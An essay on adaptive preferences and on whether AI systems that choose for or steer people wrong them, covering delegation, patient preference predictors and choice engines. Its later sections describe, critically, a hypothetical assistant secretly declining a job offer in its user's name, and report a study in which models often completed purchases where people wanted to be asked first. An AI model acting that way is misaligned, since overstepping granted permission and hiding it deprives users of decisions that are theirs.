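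Some widows probably did prefer to eat less so that their children could eat more. The philosopher Serene Khader points out that this can be a rational response to a situation that is unlikely to change. A widow may care more about her children than about herself, or may need them to be strong enough to look after her later. Begon therefore distinguishes two ways a preference can mislead. It may be a poor guide to what is good for the person, or to what the person is entitled to.

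| | Good guide to what they are entitled to | Poor guide to what they are entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| **Good guide to what is good for them** | Someone who wants enough to eat | The widow who feeds her children first |
| **Poor guide to what is good for them** | The fox, who has no right to the grapes | A hostage who grows fond of her captor and doesn't want to leave |

The widow has made no mistake, so anyone who wants to help her has no reason to correct her thinking. But it would be outrageous to send her less food because she was willing to do without it.

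### How the person came to have the preference

Two cases help test the rival accounts of when a preference is suspect. Ruth is the third wife of a man in a strict religious community. He keeps the money and decides whom she may visit, and she defends the marriage warmly to her sister, who left. Daniel has been deaf from birth. He has a job, a family and many friends who use sign language, and he says he would refuse a cure if doctors invented one.

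Elster's test concerns the history of a preference, so we have to ask whether Ruth talked herself out of wanting anything else. The answer depends on what she is comparing her marriage with. Enoch makes this point about the polygamous Mormon wives whom Mill discussed in *On Liberty*. A woman who would rather be a third wife than stay unmarried in the same community may be choosing the better of two options. So may a woman who stays because she would lose everyone she knows by leaving, although it is unjust that leaving would cut her off from them. To find out whether Ruth's preference has adapted, we would need to know whether she would still choose this marriage if she could have an equal one, and why.

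By Enoch's own test, a preference is not fully autonomous if conditions that violated the person's rights shaped it in the appropriate way, "even if endorsed". Ruth's preference fails this test if her community brought her up to believe that a wife has no business with money.

Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, replies with the case of a gay man in a violently homophobic society. The man likes to solve his problems by himself, but he can't stop the attacks and the police intimidation alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over the years he comes to value working with them for its own sake. Although oppression shaped this preference, the preference seems as much his own as any could be.

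Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's test is circular. Whether a society is unjust depends partly on whether people get what they want, leaving out suspect wants, but on Enoch's test we can't tell which wants are suspect until we know whether the society is unjust. We could escape the circle by calling a rule such as "wives may not own money" unjust whether or not the wives mind it. But that requires a view about what people are entitled to, which Nussbaum thought Elster's account lacked.

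In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Pettigrew examines how injustice produces a preference. He describes Holt, who has never wanted children but has one because of social penalties and pressure from a partner. Raising the child changes Holt's mind, and games that had seemed dull come to seem a way of forming a bond. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to a second child, the consent is fully effective, because the new preference came from paying attention to parenthood itself. It would be less than fully effective if Holt had come to want children out of fear of being punished for not wanting them, or because nobody had ever described a good life without them.

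This is the most plausible of the historical tests, but it is hard to apply to Ruth. She has given her marriage her full attention for twenty years, and some of what she loves about it is probably real. She was also afraid when she began, and she has never attended to any other way of living. Pettigrew's account gives us reason to ask how much each of these contributed, but it is hard to see how Ruth or anyone else could tell.

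The historical tests give odd results for Daniel. He grew up knowing that he would never hear, and that may well have influenced what he wants. But most hearing people became attached to hearing without ever having tried being deaf. Enoch's test could also count against him if, for example, he came to love the deaf community because hearing children had shut him out. That result would be as strange as telling the activist that his love of working with others isn't his own.

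### What the preference is for

Nussbaum thinks Elster's test would make too many preferences suspect. Adults who no longer dream of being the world's best opera singer have adjusted to reality, perhaps without noticing, and this is often a good thing. On her view, a change of preference is a problem only if it leads someone to prefer what they shouldn't. For example, SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women, made educational videos to make women more aware of their options. She argues that nobody would say the videos had corrected women's preferences if they had taught women to hide in the house all day, and that we approve of the videos because we already think self-respect and economic independence are good.

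Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, also concludes that we need a theory of the good to identify adaptive preferences. Her examples come from development work, where she thinks that treating these preferences as non-autonomous leads people to identify the wrong preferences and gives public institutions poor guidance.

Ruth's preference fails this kind of test, because she has no money of her own and can't go where she likes. But the content of a preference can't be all that matters. Pettigrew cites Virginia Woolf's portrait of the "Angel in the House", who took the leg if there was chicken and sat in the draught if there was one. A man with the same preferences who had grown up in a fairly equal society and thought hard about them might strike us as odd, but almost admirable. Nussbaum can answer that he could have had the breast whenever he wanted it, whereas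 the Angel couldn't. That is a good answer, but it appeals to the opportunities they had, not to the content of their preferences.

Begon worries that Nussbaum's approach is circular, since people with reliable preferences are supposed to help draw up the list of central capabilities, but people count as reliable only if they value what is on it. Her own test requires only that people have *had* a capability before we treat their rejection of it as evidence about what everyone needs. By this test, a monk who gave up his possessions can tell us something about living without them, but Ruth's defence of her marriage is no evidence that women don't need their own money, because she has never had any.

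Daniel's case is the subject of Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*. As Begon presents it, the argument against Nussbaum goes roughly like this:

1. The capability approach treats a physical disability as the lack of some basic good, such as the use of one's senses.
2. So it must hold that Daniel's life can't be as good as a similar life with hearing.
3. It treats a preference for something worse, formed in response to limited options, as adaptive.
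4. So it must disregard Daniel when he says that he prefers his life as it is.

Barnes thinks the conclusion is plainly wrong. We distrust the preferences of a hostage or an abused wife because other people's wrongdoing produced their situation. We don't distrust a gay man who wouldn't want to be straight, even if being gay makes his life harder, because his sexuality is a fact about him, not a wrong done to him. Barnes thinks the same is true of disability. In *Disability, Minority, and Difference*, Barnes (2009) accepts that a disability may still be a harm in a restricted sense. Daniel could lose something by never hearing music and still have a life that is no worse overall.

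Begon agrees that we should listen to Daniel, but she rejects the first step of the argument. She says that using one's senses needn't mean using all five, and quotes a writer without sight or hearing whose world of touch "breathes and throbs with life". Daniel can also communicate, work and make friends. Where deaf people lack these opportunities, she blames schools and employers that cater only for the hearing. She thinks chronic pain and severe paralysis are different, because they take away central capabilities however society is arranged. If a woman who has been in pain since childhood says she doesn't mind it, she may be right about her own life, but her view is no reason to spend less on pain relief.

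Begon's view implies that deaf people who had all the central capabilities would not be entitled to a cure, even if one existed. She compares them with very ugly people, some of whom would like to be beautiful but aren't entitled to be. This seems harsh on a man who lost his hearing at forty and badly wants it back. Her view doesn't rest on Daniel's contentment, so she avoids the mistake in the widows' case of letting satisfied people determine what others are entitled to. But she has to say that the man's loss is not a matter of justice, and many people will find that harder to believe than the claim that Daniel is well off.

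The woman in pain is a difficult case for Barnes's test, because her condition is as much a fact about her as Daniel's deafness is about him. We may be right to trust what she says about her own life, but that doesn't settle what a health service owes to other people in pain. Begon's distinction works better here because it separates these two questions.

### Whether the person stands by the preference

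The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences and thinks many of them are fully rational. He separates the good ones from the bad ones by whether the person would endorse them on reflection. If she would, she has good reason to act on them, even if the options she had did much to shape them.

This test gives the right answer about Daniel, and for a good reason, since he has thought about being deaf and is happy with it. It also gives authority to the choices of people who have made the best of a disappointment, such as the failed composer. But Ruth will probably pass too. Her sister has made her defend her marriage, so she has thought about it more than most wives have.

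A wife's endorsement of her own preferences might be a product of her marriage. Pettigrew describes a gay man from a deeply religious community who comes to prefer relationships with women, then to prefer being a man who has that preference, and so on at every higher level. Friedman's example of a wife shows that the higher preference can even be the suspect one. She wants to leave the dishes but also wishes she had no such desires, and the desire to leave them seems more her own.

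Bruckner could require Ruth to reflect with more information, for instance after spending a few months with her sister. But he doesn't think she needs full information about every alternative, which would be far too much to ask, and there is no obvious place to draw the line between the two. The test is still useful for ruling preferences out. If Ruth doesn't endorse her preference on reflection, nobody should rely on it as a reason to leave things as they are.

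### Doubting a preference and overruling it

Even if Ruth's preference is a poor guide to what is good for her, that alone doesn't give anyone permission to take her out of the house. Enoch thinks the case against interfering is weaker when injustice has shaped a person's preferences, but he is cautious about applying this to politics, partly because Ruth has sovereignty over her own life. If her marriage really is the best option she has, he thinks banning it without improving the others would add insult to injury. Officials would also find it very hard to discover which description fits her, and it might be wrong to ask her the questions needed to find out.

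Outsiders may also be too quick to see adaptation. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, found that people often attribute adaptive attitudes to her. The survey measured onlookers' opinions, not the woman's own attitudes, and she may be staying only until she has enough money to leave.

In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, Khader discusses claims that teenage girls in Africa and Vietnam have trouble finishing school because they can't make decisions or imagine expressing an opinion. She says such claims have become a staple of stories about women in the global South. They can easily distract people from simpler explanations, such as parents being unable to pay the fees, a problem that lessons in self-confidence won't solve.

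Khader still thinks public institutions should act. Her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, as described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, argues for a "deliberative perfectionist" approach. The approach is perfectionist because it relies on a view of what a flourishing life includes, but it is meant to respect the women's agency and culture and to help them achieve their own deeply held desires to flourish. For example, an agency working with widows who go hungry might ask what stops them from eating, then offer a midday meal at the clinic, which they couldn't easily give away to their families. The agency would be judging that eating too little is bad for them, whatever they say, but it wouldn't force anyone to eat. This fits the view of most capability theorists, who want people to have the opportunity to be well fed and to decide for themselves how much to eat.

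A new option can put pressure on the person who receives it, as Velleman's argument about euthanasia suggests. If the state offered Ruth a flat of her own, her sister might start to blame her for staying. But that would be a much smaller burden than the one Velleman's patient would face, and Ruth would gain a real alternative.

Her consent also matters to people who have no wish to overrule her. Pettigrew imagines a host whose family punished her whenever she wanted anything for herself, and who therefore offers a visitor an ornament. He thinks it is wrong for the visitor to take it, though less wrong than if she hadn't offered. The visitor can decline without overriding any choice about how she lives. Ruth's husband is in a similar position. Even if the police should respect her decision to stay, he can't use it to excuse the way he treats her, and he could give her half the money without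 overriding that decision.

### Causes that leave the value of choice intact

A diner who likes chillies because his parents cooked with them can still order well for himself, but not if an electrode in his brain produces the order. Scanlon holds that people can likewise choose for themselves on the basis of any preferences that come from heredity and environment, which helps to explain why Ruth's choice still counts for something. He credits the point to David Hume, who thought that responsibility requires the "liberty of spontaneity", roughly the freedom to act on one's own motives, and not freedom from causes.

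The fox who has stopped liking grapes therefore chooses well when he walks away. The fox who has only told himself that they are sour would still enjoy them, so his choice is a poor guide to what will please him. It is still far less disconnected from his tastes than a choice produced by an electrode. Ruth may resemble either fox. If she would be happier elsewhere, her choice has less instrumental value for her than she thinks. But it can still express her loyalty and her faith, and officials who made it for her would mark her as unfit to run her own life, as her husband already does.

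But on the view Scanlon used to defend Rawls against Nozick, Ruth can still complain if others didn't do enough to give her good alternatives. Her choice still counts despite her upbringing, but it doesn't show that her community gave her a fair one.

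## Whether an AI that chooses better in a person's place wrongs them

People can only guess what someone else really wants. An AI system with years of a person's messages, purchases and medical records might do better. Suppose it picks things that suit the person better than what they would have picked, and goes ahead without asking. Anyone who thinks choice matters only for its results should welcome this.

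### The argument against it

Someone who doesn't welcome it could argue as follows:

1. The AI's selection would suit the person better, by their own standards, than the one they would have made.
2. So the instrumental value of the choice counts in favour of letting the AI make it.
3. If the AI goes ahead uninvited, the person still loses the representative and symbolic value of the choice.
4. Nobody may impose losses like these on a person without that person's agreement.
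5. So bypassing the person, which means settling a matter that belongs to them when they have neither chosen the result nor agreed that another should choose, wrongs them.

Steps 1 and 2 are concessions to the AI's defenders. If the AI chose worse than the person, bypassing them would also deprive them of the instrumental value of choosing, and the objection would be stronger.

Step 4 is too strong, because a person can lose something valuable without anyone wronging them. If another buyer gets the flat that Nora wanted, she loses a home that would have expressed her taste, but she never had the right to decide who got the flat. So step 4 must be limited to matters that are the person's own, as Feinberg's sovereignty and Darwall's authority to make demands are. On Scanlon's theory, how much trouble it would be to ask also matters. A more defensible step 4 is that, in a matter that is the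 person's own, nobody may impose these losses when they could easily have asked.

### How well models predict what people want

To test step 1 directly, researchers would have to let an AI choose for some people, let others choose for themselves, and compare how well the results suited them. Most experiments instead test whether a model can predict what a person will choose, which is easier. Even perfect prediction wouldn't establish step 1, because an AI that always picked what Nora would have picked would make the same mistakes and do no better than Nora.

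In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 American adults choose between two lotteries 13 times, write instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them, and then make 13 new choices themselves. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of the new choices from the earlier ones and 71% from the instructions, compared with 50% by chance. It predicted as well from two earlier choices as from the instructions, so people seem to be poor at describing what they want. The model was also least accurate for people who often broke the standard rules of rational choice under risk. If breaking those rules is a mistake, the people who would gain most from a better chooser are the hardest to predict.

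Other researchers build "digital twins", models that predict how a particular person would answer new questions. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), one set of twins, based on 2,058 Americans, was about 72% accurate, or 88% as accurate as the people themselves were when they answered the same questions again. These figures imply that people repeated their own answers only about 82% of the time. In a consumer-choice experiment in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins predicted fewer than 60% of individual choices.

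People's inconsistency limits how well any predictor can do. If Nora would pick blue curtains on Tuesday and green ones on Friday, there may be no right answer for the AI to predict, and asking her settles the question.

Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, gave six models the profiles of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories and asked them to predict each person's life satisfaction. The models correctly predicted that richer people are more satisfied on average, but they understated the spread among people with similar incomes by 24% to 60%. Any forecaster with limited information will understate the spread somewhat, because the safest guess is close to the average for similar people. Such guesses are least accurate for unusual people, such as a very happy man with little money. Mill had the same complaint about outsiders who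 rely on general presumptions.

Step 1 is therefore most plausible for small, frequent choices, such as which film to watch, since software already ranks films about as well as viewers do. It has much less support for choices that people make once. Better models may improve on these figures, though, so it is worth granting step 1 to see whether the conclusion follows.

### Groceries, a hip and a job abroad

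Suppose Nora has an AI assistant that can spend her money and answer her messages, and that her hospital uses a similar system.

| What the AI does | Could anyone have asked her? | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reorders her coffee and switches to a brand she will prefer | Yes, with a message | Almost nothing |
| Picks one of two treatments for her painful hip, and her surgeon arranges it | Yes, at her appointment | A say over her own body, and her standing with the surgeon |
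| Secretly turns down a job abroad in her name, and arranges for her to meet a man it expects her to marry | Yes, at any time | Much of what her career and marriage would say about her |
| Predicts whether she would want resuscitation, when a stroke has left her unconscious | No | Nothing that she could still have had |

Knowing what someone likes is different from having permission to buy it for them, as the coffee example shows. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let software complete a purchase by itself. In the paper's example, an AI finds a discounted wide-toed shoe for a shopper who hates narrow ones. Whether the AI should buy the shoe also depends on how good the product information is, whether she can return it, what she normally pays and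 whether there is any real hurry.

Researchers asked fifteen people to imagine themselves as particular customers and say how far an AI could go in 270 shopping and hotel-booking cases. Most answers were "confirm first". Sixteen models often went ahead where people wanted them to stop, even when a model had recorded that product information was missing. The researchers had told the models that the customer didn't want unnecessary interruptions, which probably encouraged this. The fifteen people weren't spending their own money, and two of them were among the researchers.

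Shimizu and colleagues also trained software to predict where each person draws the line. After 30 to 40 of a person's judgements, its median accuracy on that person's other judgements was 79%. If Nora marks forty examples knowing that her assistant will act on the pattern, she has given it something close to an instruction. But if the assistant infers her limits from purchases she never got round to complaining about, nobody has asked her anything, and a prediction of what she would permit is not permission.

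If Nora has told the assistant to keep her stocked with coffee, her instruction covers the reorder but may not cover the new brand. If she has told it nothing, her complaint is about as serious as Enoch's when his daughter kept the salt from him, and a refund and an apology will probably settle it.

Her hip is different because doctors should usually be guided by the wishes of an adult with capacity, as *Paediatric Preference Prediction* notes. A surgeon can't operate on Nora without her knowledge, so he would most likely bypass her by withholding information. Suppose the system predicts that she will be happier with tablets, and he prescribes them without telling her that she could have an operation. He could easily have told her about both treatments and the system's prediction. She could then have used the prediction and still made the final decision herself.

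In the third case the AI closes off the job abroad without Nora's knowledge. She accepts a job near her parents, believing it was the best she could get, much like the woman in Wall's example who thinks she has several options but has only one. (Arranging for her to meet the man is closer to steering, since she can still refuse him.) Because nobody knows, nobody thinks less of her and she feels no humiliation. Her symbolic loss is therefore small or absent, but most people would say this is the worst thing the AI does to her.

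So the wrong must come from something else. Nora will tell her friends that she stayed near home because of how her career went, and she'll be mistaken about her own life. The job doesn't express how she weighs her parents against her ambitions, because she never got to weigh them. The decision about where to live was also hers to make, whatever it would have expressed. If she learns the truth in ten years and is glad, her gladness will prove as little as the contented solicitor's thanks to her parents.

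### When nobody can ask

When Nora is unconscious, someone else has to decide for her. Doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a relative, whose job is to decide as the patient would have. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, report that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack capacity when key decisions arise, and that surrogates misjudge their relatives' wishes in around a third of hypothetical cases. Many surrogates also find the responsibility agonising.

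In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. It would use large surveys and facts such as a patient's age, religion and education to estimate what the patient would want. The estimate could inform the family's discussion, or doctors could follow it unless the family objected or there was a compelling reason not to.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning. Its models predicted whether 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing would want resuscitation if their hearts stopped. They were right up to 70.6% of the time and did better than the participants' own partners. How impressive this is depends on how much people's preferences differ. If two-thirds of patients wanted resuscitation, a hospital that resuscitated everyone would be right 67% of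 the time.

Critics objected that deciding by statistics about other people doesn't respect the patient. If doctors let Nora die because retired teachers of her age usually refuse resuscitation, they aren't treating the decision as hers, even if they guess correctly. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed a personalized version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They would train a language model further on the patient's emails, blog posts and medical records, and doctors would use it to predict what she would want. No finished prototype existed when they returned to the subject in 2026.

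Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalized version is still open to the objection. If Nora once wrote down what she would want, her family should read it, because training a model on it would lose the context, such as whether she was joking. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model can only use patterns in its general training data, such as a link between ordering Chinese food, watching horror films and refusing life support. The family may not be able to tell whether an answer comes from what she wrote or from those patterns. Marchegiani would rather have software that finds the patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word, with their dates and sources.

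In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model could give reasons for the family to check, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live without being able to communicate. That example rather supports Marchegiani, since the family would then want to see the email. But her two possibilities leave out indirect evidence about a particular patient. Nora may never have mentioned resuscitation, yet have refused sedatives, discharged herself early from hospital twice and chosen independence over comfort for forty years. A model might find that pattern where a search for statements would not. In the lottery experiment, past choices were at least as informative as written instructions, although those choices closely resembled the new ones.

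They also disagree about accuracy. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which a model that had interviews with each participant was about 85% accurate. Marchegiani replies that the whole interview fit in the model's input, while years of emails would not. The model's raw accuracy was also lower than 85%. *Synthetic Personalities* explains that the researchers measured accuracy relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers.

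Funer and Hempeler raise an objection that would apply even to a perfect predictor. In an advance directive, a competent person sets out what treatment they want if they lose capacity. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that a directive is an act and not merely evidence of what the person would choose. Similarly, someone who signs a will gives her house away, and doesn't just reveal who she would like to have it. A prediction that a patient would have signed a directive doesn't have the same force as a signed one. Earp and colleagues accept that respecting autonomy takes more than satisfying preferences, and most people in the debate agree that doctors should follow what the patient has said, then what she would probably have wanted, and only then her best interests.

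This objection shows why a directive is better than a prediction, but it doesn't show that a prediction is worse than a relative's guess. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, which reports a survey of German physicians, uses a distinction like Enoch's. When a patient can't decide, neither an AI nor a relative can do anything for her autonomy as sovereignty, but either can help make the treatment fit what she cared about. The surgeon can bypass only someone they could have asked, so the fifth step of the argument doesn't apply when Nora is unconscious.

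She may still have cared how others would decide for her. Some people would want their daughter to make the decision even if software would guess better, because the daughter loves them. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that would respect such preferences. While people are still well, the predictor could draft a directive for them to correct and approve, so that its output becomes their own decision.

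### Whether a machine can insult anyone

The AI's defenders can object to step 3. They may say that Nora loses symbolic value only if someone looks down on her, and that software doesn't look down on anybody. The flatmate who turned off Martin's alarm thought Martin couldn't manage his own life, while the assistant has no such opinion of Nora.

Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that judges or doctors themselves wrong a person when they leave a life-altering decision about that person to an AI. In her view, they fail to give the person "recognition respect", which requires someone to appreciate what is at stake for the person and take the decision on themselves. She thinks this is so even if the AI reaches the same decision human experts would.

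Her argument explains what may be wrong with letting software decide who goes to prison. But a defendant doesn't get to choose her own sentence, so the argument doesn't explain what is wrong with bypassing someone on a decision that is hers to make. A surgeon could agonise over the system's recommendation, adopt it and tell Nora nothing. He would have taken responsibility for the decision but still bypassed her.

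A simpler reply is that people decide whether an AI consults the person it chooses for. If a hospital's managers configure its system so that patients never hear about their options, the managers are disrespecting those patients.

But if the AI chooses better than everybody, no one has to see being bypassed as a sign that they are less capable than their neighbours, just as it isn't humiliating to be worse at sums than a calculator. That meets the last of Scanlon's four conditions for restricting people for their own good.

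This objection has some force, but the other three conditions remain. Losing the choice of a coffee isn't serious, but Nora would lose a great deal of self-expression if someone else settled her career. And if the executives of the company that makes Nora's assistant still pick their own jobs, they have put themselves above their customers.

### Small choices and likely agreement

Another objection is that most choices are trivial. In *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) distinguish local autonomy, which concerns particular decisions, from global autonomy, which concerns a person's life as a whole. A woman may have global autonomy even if her employer ignores her views on which projects she gets. Another may have local autonomy over how she does the housework but no say in whether to spend her life on it. An AI that picks Nora's coffee slightly reduces her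 local autonomy and barely affects her global autonomy.

That is true of the coffee. But if the assistant also picks Nora's meals, books and walks, and decides which friends she sees, she ends up rather like Florence, the horse whose ranger plans every minute of her day, even though each loss is small. People also get most of their practice in finding out what they like from small choices. If a thousand of these choices don't matter to Nora, someone can ask her once whether the assistant may make them all.

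The AI's defenders may reply that it didn't need to ask Nora, because she would have agreed. If such predictions were right 97% of the time, 30,000 of every million customers would get something they would have refused. Even for the others, as Enoch argues, hypothetical consent doesn't answer a complaint about sovereignty. Hypothetical consent has most weight when nobody can ask the person, as after Nora's stroke. It has least in the case of the job abroad, where asking would have been almost no trouble compared with what was at stake.

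An assistant that checked with Nora before every purchase would be a burden and hardly worth having. That is a good reason for her to delegate some choices, but it doesn't entitle anyone to assume that she has.

### What makes delegation genuine

When Nora delegates, the coffee that arrives may be the same as if the assistant had acted uninvited, but she has chosen to let it decide, like Walker's patient who asked his daughter to decide. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, draws a similar line between "consented guidance" and "technocratic imposition". In consented guidance, users authorise a system to help them live up to their own goals, whereas in technocratic imposition others define or enforce those goals for them.

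Delegating can even serve a person's autonomy. Danaher (2019), in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*, describes using an app that blocked his other apps while he finished his chapter. He thinks it promoted his autonomy because he had chosen the restriction so that he could do what he most wanted.

For delegation to be genuine, Nora has to know that the assistant is choosing, roughly what it bases its choices on, and who else profits from them. If page 40 of its terms allows it to decline job offers in her name, her click on "Agree" doesn't cover the job abroad, for the same reason that a software update can't cost someone half their income. She needn't be a good judge of AI systems. In the lottery experiment, participants could leave their choices to the AI that had seen their earlier choices or to the one that had their instructions, and they picked the better one no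 more often than chance. They were still delegating, because a person can freely choose a poor delegate. But a company that hides how often its assistant gets things wrong withholds information she needs to choose well.

Nora also has to be able to take the choice back. For small things, notice and an easy veto may be enough, as when the assistant tells her in the morning what it will order that evening. Danaher's app seems to be an exception, since it would be useless if he could switch it off the moment he got bored. Schelling's buyer also needs to restrict his own later choices. But Danaher knew what he was locking himself out of, and such a lock can end at a time he has set, whereas an assistant that Nora can never dismiss has replaced her as the one who chooses. Her power to dismiss it can also become a formality, since after it has managed her savings for twenty years, she may no longer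 understand them well enough to take over.

Finally, the assistant has to stay within the permission Nora gave it. "Keep me stocked" doesn't authorise it to buy low-fat cheese for the good of her heart. She can set limits of the kind Shimizu and colleagues studied, such as letting it buy only things she can return. She can also ask only for advice and make the final choice herself. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a negotiation experiment, 107 participants preferred an AI that advised them and 47 preferred one that acted for them, although the one that acted for them produced better results.

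Very personal choices can be delegated too, within limits. Nora might ask an AI to find her a husband, as some people ask their parents, and keep the right to refuse anyone it finds. Her marriage would then reflect less of her own judgment of people, but she would have chosen to give that up.

### Who does the wrong

If the assistant turns down the job abroad, it isn't obvious who has wronged Nora. On Darwall's view, we wrong someone by ignoring a demand they have the authority to make, so only someone who can recognise and respond to such a demand can do this kind of wrong. It is doubtful whether any present AI system can recognise and respond to demands in the sense he has in mind. Even if one could, the people behind it would still be responsible, just as a manager is when an employee carries out his bad instructions.

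Nora can direct her complaint at the people who could have made sure that someone asked her. If she set the assistant to ask first and it went ahead anyway, her complaint is mainly against the developer, especially if the developer's tests had shown that the model tends to overstep. If the model would normally have asked, but a retailer switched the question off to sell more coffee, her complaint is against the retailer. Both are at fault if the developer sold the retailer a switch that had no other use.

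The surgeon's position is different because he has a duty to Nora as his patient. Even if the software company did everything properly, including warning users that the system's predictions are no substitute for a conversation, he would still owe her that conversation, and "the system recommended it" wouldn't excuse him.

In some cases, nobody may have wronged Nora. If the developer tested the assistant thoroughly, the retailer left the safeguards on, and Nora lost the job because of a fault that no one could reasonably have foreseen, the company is in a similar position to the officials who did all they could at the waste site. She has still lost something important, and the company should try to get the offer back for her. If it doesn't fix the fault and the same thing happens to another customer, that customer has a complaint against it.

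## AI that steers a choice and leaves it formally with the person

Nora's assistant could have kept her near her parents without turning down the job abroad in her name. Suppose she has asked it to help her find work, and sixty openings suit her. It could get her to take the local job in any of these ways and still leave the decision to her:

- Selecting: it shows her five of the sixty openings, and the job abroad isn't one of them.
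- Ordering: it shows her all sixty, with the local job at the top and the job abroad on the fourth page.
- Setting a default: it drafts an acceptance of the local job and sends it on Friday unless she stops it.
- Persuading: it brings up the job abroad late at night, just after reminding her of her father's hospital appointment.

This is steering, which leaves the choice formally with the person but arranges it so that they choose a particular way. Selecting comes closest to bypassing, because Nora can't weigh a job she has never heard of, though she could still find it by searching herself.

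### The case for choice engines

Sunstein and Thaler's "nudges" steer people in this way for their own good. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) admits that one weakness of nudges is that they usually treat everyone alike. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks can deter people without self-control problems much more than people who have them. In one large sample, the average person would have paid about $1 not to see the warnings. Reports on home energy use save people money on average, but some people would pay not to receive them.

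Such a policy can look successful and still do harm. In a made-up example, 100 people see a warning about alcohol, of whom 80 drink sensibly and 20 drink too much. The warning leads 40 of the sensible drinkers to drink less, each losing a pleasure worth 1, and 4 of the heavy drinkers to drink less, each gaining better health worth 5. Although 44 people now drink less, the total effect is a loss of 20 (20 − 40 = −20). If only the heavy drinkers had seen the warning, the total effect would have been a gain of 20.

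Sunstein therefore wants AI to help tailor the advice. A "choice engine" recommends what to choose, based on information people give it about themselves and their preferences. Many people have what psychologists call present bias, meaning they give too little weight to the future, so they may refuse to pay $800 more for a car that would save them $8,000 over ten years. An engine could mark the more economical car "Best For You" and show the others on request. For pensions, it might offer a menu, or it might show an "are you sure?" prompt and require several clicks before someone could pick a plan with high fees. It might even forbid some plans, which would no longer be steering.

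In *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein argues that choice engines can serve liberal goals. He reads Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek as basing their defense of freedom of choice on what people know. He thinks choice engines can respect both autonomy and dignity because they can make up for missing information and bias while still letting people refuse. He also warns that the engines may be deceptive and that self-interested operators may exploit people's biases, and he wants legal safeguards.

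Sunstein is right that a policy with good average results can still be bad. It is hard to tell whether an engine is correcting a mistake. If Nora picks the cheaper car, she may be neglecting her future, or she may need the $800 this year to visit her parents. An engine that treats every such choice as present bias will steer some people away from what suits them.

### Whether opting out is enough

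Sunstein's engines steer people towards what they would choose if "adequately informed and free from behavioral biases". Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to *Liberal AI*, objects that somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. Nora may regard a late-night snack as a lapse or as the best part of her day. If the engine's designers decide this for her, they choose the standard for how well she is doing. The engine's recommendations will also partly shape what she wants later, so her agreement will be increasingly weak evidence that it understood her.

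Cosmos Institute also thinks deference reinforces itself. The better the engine does, the more sense it makes for Nora to follow it, but following it gives her less practice at judging for herself. She can always opt out, but after ten years she may not be able to tell when she should.

The essay cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work but 17% lower on exams they took without it. This is good evidence that help can get in the way of learning, but deciding what one wants is a different skill from schoolwork. If the engine picks Nora's car, she gets less practice at predicting what will suit her, but she still drives the car and finds out whether she likes it. That feedback is one of the two things the diner learned from. She would probably lose more by using an engine for choices that give little feedback,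 such as a pension.

The essay also mentions experienced programmers who were 19% slower with AI tools but believed they were faster. The finding concerns older tools and measures speed, not judgement, but it suggests that people are poor at noticing how much a tool helps them. This matters if being able to opt out is supposed to protect them.

### Enoch on the missing "because"

Enoch distinguishes having the final say (sovereignty) from living by one's deep commitments (non-alienation), and thinks nudging can interfere with autonomy without damaging either. In his example, he keeps kosher but sometimes weakens in front of bacon. A cafeteria owner who knows that people tend to take the food at eye level puts the bacon lower down. Enoch can still take it with no extra effort, and by leaving it he does what he cares about most, but he thinks his autonomy is still lacking something.

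Enoch compares the case to archery. A skilled archer may hit the bullseye by a fluke, in which case she didn't hit it *because* of her skill. Similarly, a choice is fully autonomous only if it fits the person's commitments because the person had the final say. A good explanation of why Enoch didn't take the bacon now has to mention where the owner put it.

Every choice has many causes, such as the weather or a colleague's kind word. Enoch therefore asks what best *explains* the choice, and the answer depends on what stands out in the context. If the owner had put the bacon there for no particular reason, its position would usually not be worth mentioning, and little autonomy would be lost. The loss also comes in degrees, since a person's own say explains less of the choice when nearly everyone accepts a default than when many people reject it.

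This makes personalised steering look worse than the cafeteria's nudge. The cafeteria owner can predict that more people will choose salad, but not what Enoch will do on Tuesday. An assistant that has learned which arrangements work on Nora may be able to predict what she will do, and the more reliably it can get her to take the local job, the less her own say explains the result. Sunstein proposes personalisation as a remedy for crude nudges, but on Enoch's account it can reduce people's autonomy more than crude nudges do, even where it serves them better.

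Intention is harder to find when software does the steering. If a job site has learned to put local jobs first because people click on them, nobody intended to keep Nora at home. Enoch allows for "structural" nudges that nobody need intend, and his account would have to include them to cover much of what AI systems do.

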